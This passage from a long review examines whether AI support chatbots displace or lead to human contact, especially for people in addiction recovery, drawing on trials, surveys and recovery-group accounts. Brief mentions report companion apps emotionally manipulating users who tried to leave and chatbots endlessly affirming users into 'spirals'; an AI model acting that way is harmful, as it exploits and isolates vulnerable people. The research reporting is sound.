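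The remaining penalty may fade as people get used to AI. After five minutes with the chatbot, Shi's participants rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human then thought as highly of it as those who had chosen it did before the conversation. Of the participants who had talked to the AI, 70% would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports on 110 people who already had AI companions and talked to a plain new chatbot once a week. By the third week they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions, though people who already like AI companions are the most likely to warm to another.

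Some of AI's advantages could also fade with familiarity. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people at first found an AI that sought a relationship with them 11 percentage points more engaging than one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI's engagement rating then fell by 0.17 points per session, while the other's rose by 0.19. At those rates, the gap would close in about 30 sessions, or a month for a person in recovery who uses a chatbot every day.

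The last argument is that an AI's lack of feelings is an advantage. A listener with no stake in someone's life has no reason to be disappointed in them, gossip about them or hold a confession against them. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 American workers who had experienced or imagined a small upset, such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when support came from an AI, and felt better as a result, whether the human alternative was a colleague or a stranger. The benefit depends on people believing that the AI has no feelings or motives, so it might shrink if chatbots seemed more like people. The researchers measured the benefit right after the conversation, and telling someone about a rude remark is much less serious than admitting a relapse.

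A relapse carries more shame, so a listener without a stake could be more valuable to someone in recovery than to these workers. But people may overestimate how harshly others will judge them. Shi's participants rated their human listeners as much less judgemental after the conversation than they had expected, by 1.23 points. Those who had chosen the AI had expected the most judgement from a human, and they would not find this out if they always got their choice. A newcomer who tells only a chatbot about a drink avoids possible contempt from an AA member, but never learns that the member would probably have described their own relapse.

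AI does not always come across as neutral. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people discussed their beliefs with a chatbot meant to change their minds. Those who were told it was an AI found the conversation less neutral, and more of a threat to their freedom, than those who were told it was a human. People may welcome a listener with no stake when they are confessing, but resent it when it warns them that one drink will lead to more.

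## Does using AI for support reduce contact with people?

A chatbot that comforts people well can still harm them if it leads them to see less of others. This could be serious in recovery, because sober friends, a sponsor and a home group seem to provide much of the benefit of mutual aid. But most of the evidence comes from ordinary chatbot users, whose potential benefits and harms differ from those of people in early recovery.

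### Displacement, compensation and stimulation

Researchers have three rival hypotheses about how AI use affects human contact. The displacement hypothesis is that AI reduces contact, because time spent with a chatbot can't be spent with friends, and someone who has already talked a problem through with a chatbot has less reason to call anyone about it. The compensation hypothesis is that people turn to AI because they are already lonely. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a hopeful version, in which chatbots give isolated people a cheap outlet for feelings they can't share elsewhere. The stimulation hypothesis is that AI makes human contact easier, for instance by letting a shy person rehearse a conversation.

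The same person could turn to AI because he is isolated, use it to reconnect with people, and later let it replace time with them. For example, a man who has lost touch with his friends might start talking to a chatbot, use it to work out what to say to his brother, and later drop out of his choir because he would rather stay in and talk to the chatbot.

A single survey can't show whether using AI companions reduces contact with people. Suppose people who use them see friends for five hours a week and everyone else sees friends for eight. If the users also saw friends for eight hours before they started, AI may have displaced three of those hours. If they always saw friends for five, the gap only reflects the kind of person who uses a companion. If they used to see friends for two, the companion may have helped. Researchers therefore need to measure contact before and after AI use changes,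 and preferably assign AI use at random.

| Hypothesis | Expected order of events | If non-users start | If regular users stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | AI use rises, then contact falls | Contact falls | Contact rises |
| Compensation | Contact is low, then AI use rises | Contact stays the same | Contact stays the same, though loneliness may rise |
| Stimulation | AI use rises, then contact rises | Contact rises | Contact falls |

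Studies also need to measure how much contact people have with others. People can feel less lonely while seeing fewer people, so a study that measures only loneliness could miss AI support replacing human contact.

### Giving people a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in their answers to a social health questionnaire, which asked about friendships, family and belonging. Nor did they differ in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

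On day 7, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game players, averaging 1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale. The gap was similar on day 14 and gone by day 21. Talking to Replika may have made people want more conversation, which would count as stimulation. But the scale measures how much people want or need someone to talk to right now, so a higher score could equally mean that Replika had left them unsatisfied.

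People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to believe it had helped their relationships more, but they did not tend to score higher on social health. Users may therefore be poor judges of whether a chatbot is changing their social lives.

The trial could easily have missed a small effect. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of almost half a standard deviation or more. It also did not record how many people participants saw, or for how long. Participants had signed up for a paid study rather than for a companion. Four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the app, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games.

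*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers varied the topic and whether participants typed or spoke. According to Guingrich and Graziano, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. If the trial had measured only loneliness, the result would have looked like a success. But there was no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so both changes could have happened without it.

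Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, though all of these associations were very small. This could mean that using ChatGPT displaces contact with people, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day, and loneliness may have led some to talk for longer.

The evidence for stimulation comes from more specific uses. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, thinks preparing helped them work out how to begin. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students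 who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without it, though feeling connected to a university doesn't necessarily mean seeing more people there.

### Taking AI away from regular users

Trials that introduce people to a chatbot can't show how established use has affected their social lives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid regular users to stop, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for forbidden messages.

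The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is a small effect, meaning the average person in the two-week group would be less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. The gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely. Their mood and working hours did not change significantly.

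These people had mostly not been using AI for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some of the lost contact seems to have come from small requests for help. In about 8% of the two-week group's written answers, people described asking others for help they would normally have got from AI, such as asking relatives for a recipe. Asking for a recipe is hardly emotional support, but it gives people a reason to contact their family.

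The result is the best evidence so far that AI use displaces human contact, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, so some may have made an effort to go out, or reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%). The researchers recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. About 42% of the two-week group's answers described little or no change in their social lives. And because participants gave up AI for every purpose, the experiment can't show what happens when people stop confiding in a chatbot but still use it for work.

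Displacement may build up slowly. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely when they stopped using it, while their daily minutes of use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. If so, a trial that gives new users a chatbot for three weeks would find little effect.

### Does loneliness or AI use come first?

Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. At any one time, between 26% and 30% were using chatbots socially, for example to get advice on life decisions or have regular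 conversations.

People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. People whose social use had increased then tended to feel more isolated at the next survey, as the displacement hypothesis predicts, but this second finding relied on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

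Dunn's explanation is that a general sense of connection is more stable, so a few months of chatbot use probably wouldn't shift it much. Another is that answers to a single question vary more by chance, which makes a false pattern more likely. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because the first pattern appeared on both measures and the second on only one. The surveys measured how people felt, so they can't show whether anyone saw less of their friends.

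Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people.

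The data can't establish that using AI for support reduces contact with people. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether heavy users were seeing people less than the year before or had never seen them much. The results fit equally well with people using AI to make up for contact they already lacked. The effect was also very small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact. People who started with higher well-being were also less likely to return for the second survey, though the researchers tried to correct for this.

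The study gives better evidence on how use changes over time. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the share who described them partly as companions rose from 52% to 66%. Heavier use in the first survey predicted more companionship use a year later. Someone who downloads an app for help with cravings might likewise come to treat it as a friend.

In an earlier study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users to test whether AI companions make up for a lack of friends. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, and companionship users had lower well-being. People with small networks tended to have lower well-being whether or not they used the chatbots as companions. Lonely people seem to turn to AI, but in this survey it did not make up for the friends they lacked.

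### What surveys of users add

One-off surveys can't show whether AI use or reduced contact with people came first, but they can show how many users prefer AI to people. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) estimates that 27% of American adults who use the internet have used language models for social, emotional or personal purposes. It surveyed 1,000 such users in May 2026. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 59% of respondents would rather talk to friends or family than to their AI, 27% valued both equally, and 11% preferred the AI. 24% would miss the AI a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it.

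Teenagers seem more willing to choose AI over a person. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which a third had discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a real person. Some of those conversations would otherwise have been with a friend or parent, but others might never have happened, and the survey doesn't show how many.

The largest survey is Gallup's study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most of the young people with AI companions must therefore have had a close friend, which counts against the idea that AI usually replaces friendship entirely. The survey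 doesn't rule out a smaller loss, such as seeing that friend less often.

### Why short trials and long studies disagree

Short trials have mostly found that companion chatbots don't harm people's social lives, while year-long studies link them to loneliness and less contact with people. Part of the reason is that the trials involved so little use. Ten minutes a day for three weeks adds up to three and a half hours, too little to take much time from friends, whereas some people who seek out a companion chatbot spend that long with it in one evening.

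The two kinds of study also follow different people. Trials assign a chatbot to volunteers who may have no particular use for one, whereas long studies follow people who chose to use one. The long studies are therefore more realistic but harder to interpret, because whatever led someone to a chatbot may also be making them lonelier. A slow falling-out with a sister, for example, could increase both loneliness and chatbot use for months. Folk and Dunn took account of events such as moving house and breaking up with a partner, but no questionnaire can cover everything that might isolate someone.

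The results also depend on what researchers measure. A chatbot can briefly improve someone's mood without improving their social life over the following months, and in both De Freitas's experiments and the trial of the chatbot Sam, the relief did not build up. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research suggesting that companions can improve users' mental health while possibly harming their offline relationships.

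Zhao's team detected a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation with 625 people and several rounds of questionnaires. Guingrich and Graziano's short trial had little chance of detecting a difference that small, so its result is compatible with a small amount of displacement. Overall, lonely people probably turn to AI, regular use probably displaces a little contact with people on average, and rehearsing a particular conversation probably makes that conversation more likely to happen.

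### Depending on a chatbot

Averages can hide a minority who are badly affected. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts, 32% use that interfered with work, school or other duties, 23% failed attempts to cut down, and 19% distress on stopping. Several of these are also signs of substance use disorder, although stopping a chatbot does not cause seizures, as stopping alcohol can.

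The researchers grouped the accounts by what had drawn people in. In 125 cases people had become absorbed in invented stories and characters, and in 86 they had become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner. Another 13 people could not stop asking a chatbot questions. Loneliness was a common theme in the accounts of attachment. One person had moved away and gone years without kind human company before the chatbot made them feel loved.

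Seventy-nine entries described attempts to recover. Trying to break the habit, often by deleting the app, helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. People absorbed in stories did better with a substitute such as writing, drawing or gaming, which helped in 18 of 19 cases. Making real connections helped all four of the people with companion attachments who tried it, but none of the three who were absorbed in stories. These numbers are far too small to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the idea that people who had used a chatbot in place of human company needed that company to give it up.

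Reddit posts can't show how common such dependence is, since people who use chatbots without trouble have no reason to post about quitting. Researchers have no agreed definition of chatbot addiction, and some doubt that it is a distinct condition because they see too little evidence that it seriously impairs people's lives. The posts do show that some users consider themselves impaired.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the roles that AI companions play, using 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. AI romantic partners were often linked to strong attachment, but signs of disruption to users' relationships and personal goals were more common with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). This matters for recovery apps because a coach is closer to a sponsor than a romantic partner is. But people may go to a coach because their relationships and goals are already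 in trouble, and the researchers inferred the signs from posts, without interviewing or diagnosing anyone.

KEYT, a Californian television station, reported on research in which the size of young people's social circles, and even their loneliness, barely predicted whether they came to depend on AI. Feeling like a burden to others, feeling unable to be themselves and having no one to turn to did predict it.

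### Mutual aid for quitting chatbots

People who want to stop using chatbots have begun to form groups similar to those that help people stop drinking. 404 Media's *Inside 'AI Addiction' Support Groups* describes r/Character_AI_Recovery, a Reddit forum that Aspen Deguzman, a teenager from California, started in 2023 after losing sleep and falling behind at school. By mid-2025 it had more than 800 members. They congratulate one another on time away from the app and admit to relapses, and one post announced "about two hours clean." A similar forum, r/ChatbotAddiction, has a weekly thread in which members report how they are doing. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, a fellowship for people with compulsive technology use, now welcomes people who say they are addicted to AI.

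Members often came to these groups because they had found no help elsewhere. David, a 40-year-old web developer, told 404 Media that he had lost whole working days to chatbots and cancelled plans with his wife, and that a therapist had dismissed the problem. He later started his own forum.

The Human Line serves people who were led into what members call spirals by long conversations with chatbots that kept affirming whatever they thought. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the group now mainly offers peer support on the chat platform Discord, and that its moderators make clear this is no replacement for therapy. A member called James told Peoria Public Radio (2026) that after ChatGPT, which he described as a "frictionless environment," he had found it hard to go back to people because they have emotions and don't reply immediately.

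That difficulty would be worth testing in recovery, because AA can be frustrating. Other members talk at length about themselves, the sponsor may be at work, and some people are hard to like. If a few months with an endlessly patient chatbot make these frustrations harder to tolerate, a newcomer might leave AA even if the chatbot had not been taking time away from it. The accounts from the groups for quitting chatbots can't show how common James's experience is, or whether the groups help people stop.

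### People in recovery

Someone in early recovery may have just given up most of their friends. Therapists in Litt's trials encouraged patients to avoid friends who drank, and a person who takes that advice can spend months of evenings alone before making sober friends. The tendency to use AI to make up for missing company is likely to be strong in this period, and so is the case for a chatbot, which can keep someone company late at night when the alternative is the people they used to drink with.

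The same shortage of friends makes it more harmful when a chatbot replaces human contact. If a chatbot replaces two conversations a week, someone who has twenty will hardly notice, but a newcomer who has three, one with a sponsor and two over coffee after a meeting, will be left with one. Early recovery is also when people find a home group and a sponsor. In Project MATCH, AA seemed to help patients most when their friends and family supported their drinking, so the people who would gain most from a chatbot's company may also lose most if it keeps them from meetings.

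Zhao's results suggest how AI use could reduce contact with people even when no one confides in a chatbot. A newcomer has dozens of small questions, such as what to say at a wedding, how to start on Step Four or whether cough medicine counts. Each is a reason to phone a sponsor, and the call may turn to the row at home that morning. When a language model answers the question in seconds, the newcomer doesn't call, and misses a conversation they wouldn't have thought of as support.

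Feeling like a burden could make this worse. People who have let their families down may be reluctant to ask anyone for more help, and a chatbot never seems bothered. AA teaches that calling a sponsor helps the sponsor too, but newcomers can only learn that they aren't a burden by calling someone.

Rehearsing with an AI could also help someone ask a near-stranger to be their sponsor, since people in the rehearsal experiment became more likely to have difficult conversations of this kind. But those participants had a particular person in mind, and a newcomer who knows nobody at the meeting may not.

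The general research could mislead when applied to recovery because researchers count less time with people as a loss. For someone who has just stopped drinking, it depends on which people they see less. Someone who talks to a chatbot instead of spending Friday night with old drinking companions has less human contact but may have avoided a relapse. A study of people in recovery would therefore have to count contact with pro-drinking and pro-abstinence friends separately, as the mediation studies of AA did.

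None of the studies of loneliness and companionship described here measured whether AI use reduced human contact among people recruited because they were in recovery. Guingrich and Graziano, Fang's team, Zhao's team, and Folk and Dunn studied general users, and both of Zhang's studies followed people who used Character.AI. The recovery chatbot trials enrolled such people but did not report their contact with sponsors or meetings. The Philadelphia trial recorded 12-step attendance, but it tested A-CHESS, which was not a chatbot that patients could confide in.

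## Can AI tools lead people to human support instead of replacing it?

The strongest argument for offering AI support to people with a substance use disorder is that most of them have never had a sponsor for a chatbot to replace. According to SAMHSA (2026), the US agency that runs the main national survey of drug use, 47.2 million Americans aged 12 or older needed treatment in 2025, and 39.6 million of them (84%) got none. Mutual aid does not fill the gap. Addiction Policy Forum's *2025 National Survey Shows Declines in Substance Use Disorders* reports that 2.9 million people used a support group that year and 1.6 million saw a peer specialist or recovery coach. Even if everyone who used a support group had a current disorder, they would make up fewer than one in 15 of the 44.6 million people who had one.

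The gap is probably less serious than these totals suggest. SAMHSA counts everyone who meets the diagnostic criteria as needing treatment, and more than half of them had a mild disorder. Among adults who thought they had ever had a problem with alcohol or drugs, 73% considered themselves recovered or in recovery. The survey also can't show whether the gap is growing. In *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, SAMHSA cautions that the treatment figures can't be compared with earlier years because the questions changed.

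The survey asked adults who saw a need for treatment why they had not received it, and they could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share | What a chatbot might change |
|---|---|---|
| Thought they should manage on their own | 82.5% | Using one may feel more like self-help than treatment |
| Not ready to stop or cut back | 68.4% | It can talk about drinking without asking for a commitment |
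| Not enough time | 54.3% | It needs no travel or fixed hours |
| Worried about what people would think | 41.4% | Nobody they know has to find out |
| Did not know how or where to get treatment | 40.5% | It can look up services |
| Feared consequences such as losing a job, home or custody of children | 34.9% | Little, and a stored conversation could add to the risk |

These answers come from only about 2 million people. Addiction Policy Forum reports that the other 94.5% of the adults concerned, or 34.9 million people, had not sought treatment or did not think they should get it. People who see no problem are unlikely to download a recovery app. A general-purpose assistant may be more likely to reach them, because someone might ask it why they wake at four every morning and mention the bottle of wine they drink each night.

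The Recovery Research Institute lists distance, limited mobility, stigma, and work and family duties as barriers to attending mutual aid groups. Some people go once and leave because of the prayers. A chatbot could tell them about secular groups, which they may not know exist. In a press release from the Public Health Institute, Zemore's team concluded that SMART Recovery, LifeRing and Women for Sobriety can be as effective as AA. People chose their own groups in that research, so it can't show that a particular person would do equally well in any of them.

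### How much does a chatbot have to achieve?

For someone who already has human support, the chatbot's own benefit is only part of the calculation:

*net effect = direct benefit + (change in human involvement × what involvement is worth)*

In Zemore's comparison of online and in-person meetings, the odds of abstinence were 3.81 times as high for people with all five kinds of involvement as for people with none. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1. As a rough estimate, if the five kinds count equally, each multiplies the odds by about 1.31, the fifth root of 3.81.

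If a member with a 50% chance of staying abstinent starts using a chatbot and gives up one kind of involvement, such as having a sponsor to call, their odds of abstinence fall from 1 to 0.76, a 43% chance. The chatbot then has to raise their odds by about 31% to bring them back to 50%. For someone with no involvement to give up, any direct benefit from the chatbot is a gain.

The table follows several such members, all starting at 50%. Where the chatbot helps directly, it raises the odds by 20%, an invented figure.

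| What happens | Direct benefit | Kinds of involvement | Chance of abstinence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 20% higher odds | Loses one | 48% |
| Supplement | 20% higher odds | No change | 55% |
| Bridge | 20% higher odds | Gains one | 61% |
| Bridge that does nothing else | None | Gains one | 57% |

A chatbot that got someone into a home group but did nothing for cravings would do slightly better here than one that helped with cravings but didn't change their social life. The table also shows that a tool with a 20% direct benefit would still leave users as a group better off if it led fewer than about two in three of them to give up one kind of involvement.

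Real tools may have larger benefits. *Recovery support services as part of the continuum of care* reports that adding A-CHESS to usual care raised the odds of abstinence one year after residential treatment by 65%. A benefit of that size would outweigh the loss of one kind of involvement and nearly offset the loss of two. But A-CHESS seems to have worked by getting people into more outpatient treatment, so its result is weak evidence about a chatbot that someone uses alone.

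The example depends on the odds ratio of 3.81, which comes from an observational study and probably overstates the effect of involvement. If all five kinds together actually multiplied the odds by 1.95, which is half the effect on a logarithmic scale, one kind would multiply them by about 1.14, and the chatbot would need to raise the odds by only 14%.

The five kinds are also unlikely to matter equally, and people rarely lose just one. Someone who stops going to meetings also loses the home group, the service and the chance to lead. If a member went from all five to none, their chance would fall from 50% to 21%, and a chatbot would have to almost quadruple the odds to make up for it. The calculation also leaves out the member's sponsor and the newcomers they might have helped, who lose something too when the member drifts away.

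### Getting someone to a first meeting

Most recovery apps do little to connect people with local help. *What smartphone apps exist to support recovery from opioid use disorder?* reviewed 161 of them and found that about 47% could track things like sober days or money saved, while 8% connected users with community resources for recovery.

Apps that mention meetings may not get more people to attend them, since A-CHESS did not raise attendance among its Philadelphia users. Treatment services have long had the same problem with leaflets, and researchers have tested a solution.

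*A randomized controlled trial of intensive referral to 12-step self-help groups* (2007) assigned 345 patients starting outpatient treatment at an American veterans' service to standard or intensive referral. In standard referral, the counsellor gave the patient a schedule of local meetings and encouraged them to go. In intensive referral, the counsellor also put the patient in touch with a 12-step volunteer, agreed on attendance with them, and used a journal to check whether they had gone.

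| Result over the year | Standard referral | Intensive referral |
|---|---|---|
| Went to at least one meeting a week | 61% | 70% |
| Average involvement score | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Abstinent | 41% | 51% |

Involvement statistically explained the link between the kind of referral and later drinking and drug use, and it predicted better results beyond attendance alone. One extra patient in ten was abstinent, which is a lot for such a small change in a counsellor's routine. The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look, because two of the three differences were barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 and 0.048) and patients reported their own drinking and attendance. Nearly all of them had been in treatment before, so they may have been easier to persuade than someone who has never sought help.

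*Professional Interventions That Facilitate 12-Step Self-Help Group Involvement* (Humphreys, 1999) describes a study in which therapists phoned a current member of AA or Al-Anon, a fellowship for relatives of people who drink, during the session. The member talked to the client and arranged to go to a meeting with them, called the night before as a reminder, drove them there, and told the therapist the next day whether they had come. All ten clients who had this help went to a meeting within the month, and they went 2.3 times on average. None of the ten who got only a list of meetings and some advice went. A split that complete would happen by chance about once in 185,000 times. The study followed people for only a month.

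Getting people to attend AA doesn't guarantee that they drink less. Humphreys also reports a trial with 60 couples in which the man had a drinking problem. Adding 12-step counselling to marital therapy raised AA attendance from 15% to 82%, but six months after treatment about half the men in each group were abstinent or drinking without problems. The trial was small, and marital therapy may already have given these men much of the support they needed.

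A language-model chatbot could take over several of the steps:

- **Choosing the meeting.** It could ask where the person lives, when they are free and how they feel about prayer, and then suggest one meeting instead of forty. It would have to work from a current list, because language models sometimes invent details and a newcomer who finds a locked church hall may not try again.
- **Finding a companion.** It could help the person write to a member they have met or ring a local AA phone line. The companion has to be a human being.
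- **The night before.** It could send a reminder and explain what will happen, including that nobody has to speak.
- **The day after.** It could ask how the meeting went, and suggest a different one if the person hated it.

The clients in that study knew that a particular person would be waiting in a car outside, and that may have mattered most. A tool that copied only the parts software can do would leave this out, and a phone reminder is much easier to ignore than a waiting person.

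In many areas, AA committees run a scheme, often called "Bridging the Gap," in which a member takes someone leaving treatment to their first meetings. Volunteers might not run short as quickly as it seems. If 1% of the 39.6 million untreated Americans asked for a companion in a year, that would be about 396,000 requests. AA has roughly 1.5 million members in the United States and Canada, so about one in four would need to say yes once a year. If 10% asked, each member would have to help almost three times a year, and many members are newcomers themselves. Helping would probably also do the volunteers some good.

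Limited evidence suggests that AI can increase group attendance. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* studied patients in group therapy at five English mental health services. Patients who had an AI tool for exercises between sessions attended more sessions and dropped out less than those with ordinary worksheets. The study did not assign patients at random, and these were professional therapy groups, so it shows only that using AI between meetings need not keep people from attending.

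### Helping the helpers

AI can also assist a human helper instead of communicating directly with the person in recovery. That person still hears from someone who chose to write to them, and the helper still gets to help.

The best test of this idea used volunteers on TalkLife, an online peer-support platform for mental health. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, gave 300 of them a short lesson in empathy and asked each to answer ten real posts. Half could call up a program that suggested additions and replacements, such as "It must be a real struggle!" in place of "Don't worry!" On a scale from 0 to 6, replies written with the program scored 1.77 for empathy and unaided replies scored 1.48.

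The paper reports a 19.6% increase, but this amounts to 0.29 points on a scale where both groups scored low, and another program did the scoring. When other TalkLife users judged the replies, they preferred the assisted one only 47% of the time and the unaided one 37% of the time, with the rest tied. Volunteers who found the task hard seemed to gain most, but the researchers asked about difficulty afterwards, so using the program may have affected their answers. The people who had written the posts never saw the replies, and the researchers left out posts about suicide and self-harm.

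About 70% of the volunteers felt more confident about supporting others by the end, which may be the more useful finding for recovery. Some AA members never speak to newcomers because they don't know what to say. A program that got them started would lead to conversations between people that would not otherwise have happened.

The risk is that recipients stop trusting the messages. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PeerPen*, built a tool that drafts or revises replies to posts in online mental health communities, and interviewed 15 people who had used it. The participants found writing easier and wanted to keep control of what they sent. But they expected that once such tools were common, readers would begin to doubt even replies written entirely by people, which the researchers call authorship spillover. This is a prediction by 15 people about communities where these tools are common,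 which don't exist yet, although some of Rubin's participants already had similar doubts.

Using AI to help with paperwork raises fewer of these problems. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes a language-model tool that helps peer workers write wellness plans and find housing, jobs and benefits for the people they support. Staff at one organisation use it every day, and in tests it gave more reliable and specific information than an ordinary language model. Peer workers who spend less time searching benefit websites could spend more time with clients, unless their employer increases their caseloads.

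In Germany, *CAIA in Practice* (2026) tested AI assistance with 34 professional online counsellors, 14 of them from a national addiction service. Students played the clients, so the test could show how counsellors use such a tool but not whether it helps anyone recover.

### Alerts that bring in a coach

Software could also detect signs of trouble and alert another person. Mahoney, Finomore and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying risk factors for drug use recurrence with ecological momentary assessment*, tried this with people in West Virginia who had a current or past substance use disorder. Participants wore a ring that recorded sleep and heart rate, and answered daily questions about mood and craving. When the program predicted anxiety, stress, depression or craving well above a participant's recent average, it sent an alert to their phone suggesting they contact someone, such as a friend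 or sponsor. For half the participants, it also alerted a peer recovery specialist, who rang them.

Everyone in the trial got software that prompted them to call someone, and half also received calls from a person. Those who received calls had modestly lower anxiety, stress and depression than the others, and slightly lower craving. This is some evidence that adding calls helps more than prompts alone.

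This evidence is weak, though. The researchers enrolled 229 people but compared only the 63 who had provided enough data, so the groups may no longer have been alike. They did not measure drug use as an outcome. One in four alerts was random, to test whether calls worked better at the predicted moments, but a database fault erased the record of which alerts were random. The benefit may have come from getting regular calls, whatever prompted them.

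The practical results may matter more to anyone planning such a service. The specialist made 483 attempts to reach people, who answered the first call 36% of the time. Some phone numbers no longer worked. Mahoney and colleagues found the workload heavy and think enough staff to cover long hours could cost too much. A sponsor has fewer people to look after, but nobody has tested whether sponsors would want phone alerts about their sponsees, or whether sponsees would accept them.

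### A craving at two in the morning

Maria, the hypothetical newcomer, wakes at two after a row with her sister and wants a drink. Jo, her sponsor, is asleep. Maria opens an app and types that she is thinking of going to the all-night shop.

Suppose the app is a substitute. It asks about the row, takes her through a breathing exercise and tells her that cravings usually pass. After they talk for 40 minutes, the craving fades, and the app tells her she can come back whenever she likes. This is a good result, since she hasn't had a drink. The next night she opens the app again, and when Jo rings on Friday, she says that things are fine, which is more or less true. Three weeks later she still hasn't told Jo about any of these nights, so when the app is down one evening, Jo doesn't know that nights are the problem.

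A tool meant to lead people to human support should begin in the same way. If it only told someone to ring their sponsor at two in the morning, it would fail them when they most need help. Once the worst has passed, the app asks whether Maria would like company and finds an online meeting under way in another time zone. She doesn't feel up to it, so the app asks whether she wants Jo to know. Maria writes "Bad night, didn't drink. Can we talk before work?" and sets it to send at seven. In the morning the app asks only whether Jo has answered. If Jo hasn't, it suggests contacting the woman who gave Maria her number last Tuesday.

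To get human support through the app, Maria has to admit to a bad night, and she might find the app's questions tiresome and switch to one that just listens. So the app should ask once and accept a refusal. It should also send nothing to Jo without Maria's agreement, because people who think an app reports on them will stop telling it the truth. If Maria had been drinking heavily every day and had just stopped, the app should direct her to medical help first.

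### Who pays for a good bridge?

A company that sells subscriptions earns more when its app replaces human support than when it leads people to it. If an app costs $10 a month and Maria cancels after two months because she has found a home group, the company makes $20. If she talks to the app every night for a year, it makes $120. This can affect the product even if nobody at the company wants Maria to be isolated. A team that tests two versions and keeps whichever has more active users will tend to drop the one that sends people elsewhere. The audit of companion platforms found emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, which suggests that some companies will go beyond this kind of testing to keep users.

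Other ways of paying for these tools would create different incentives. A clinic or health insurer saves money when patients stay well, so it might pay for a tool that gets them to meetings. But if it paid for each meeting, the company that makes the tool would have reason to get people to one meeting and count that as success. Mutual aid groups could run tools themselves, though few have the money or staff.

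### The privacy of confessions

People in recovery often have serious things to confess, such as driving drunk with a child in the car. About a third of the people who gave reasons for not getting treatment feared consequences if others found out. For them, a chatbot's privacy may matter as much as how it talks to them.

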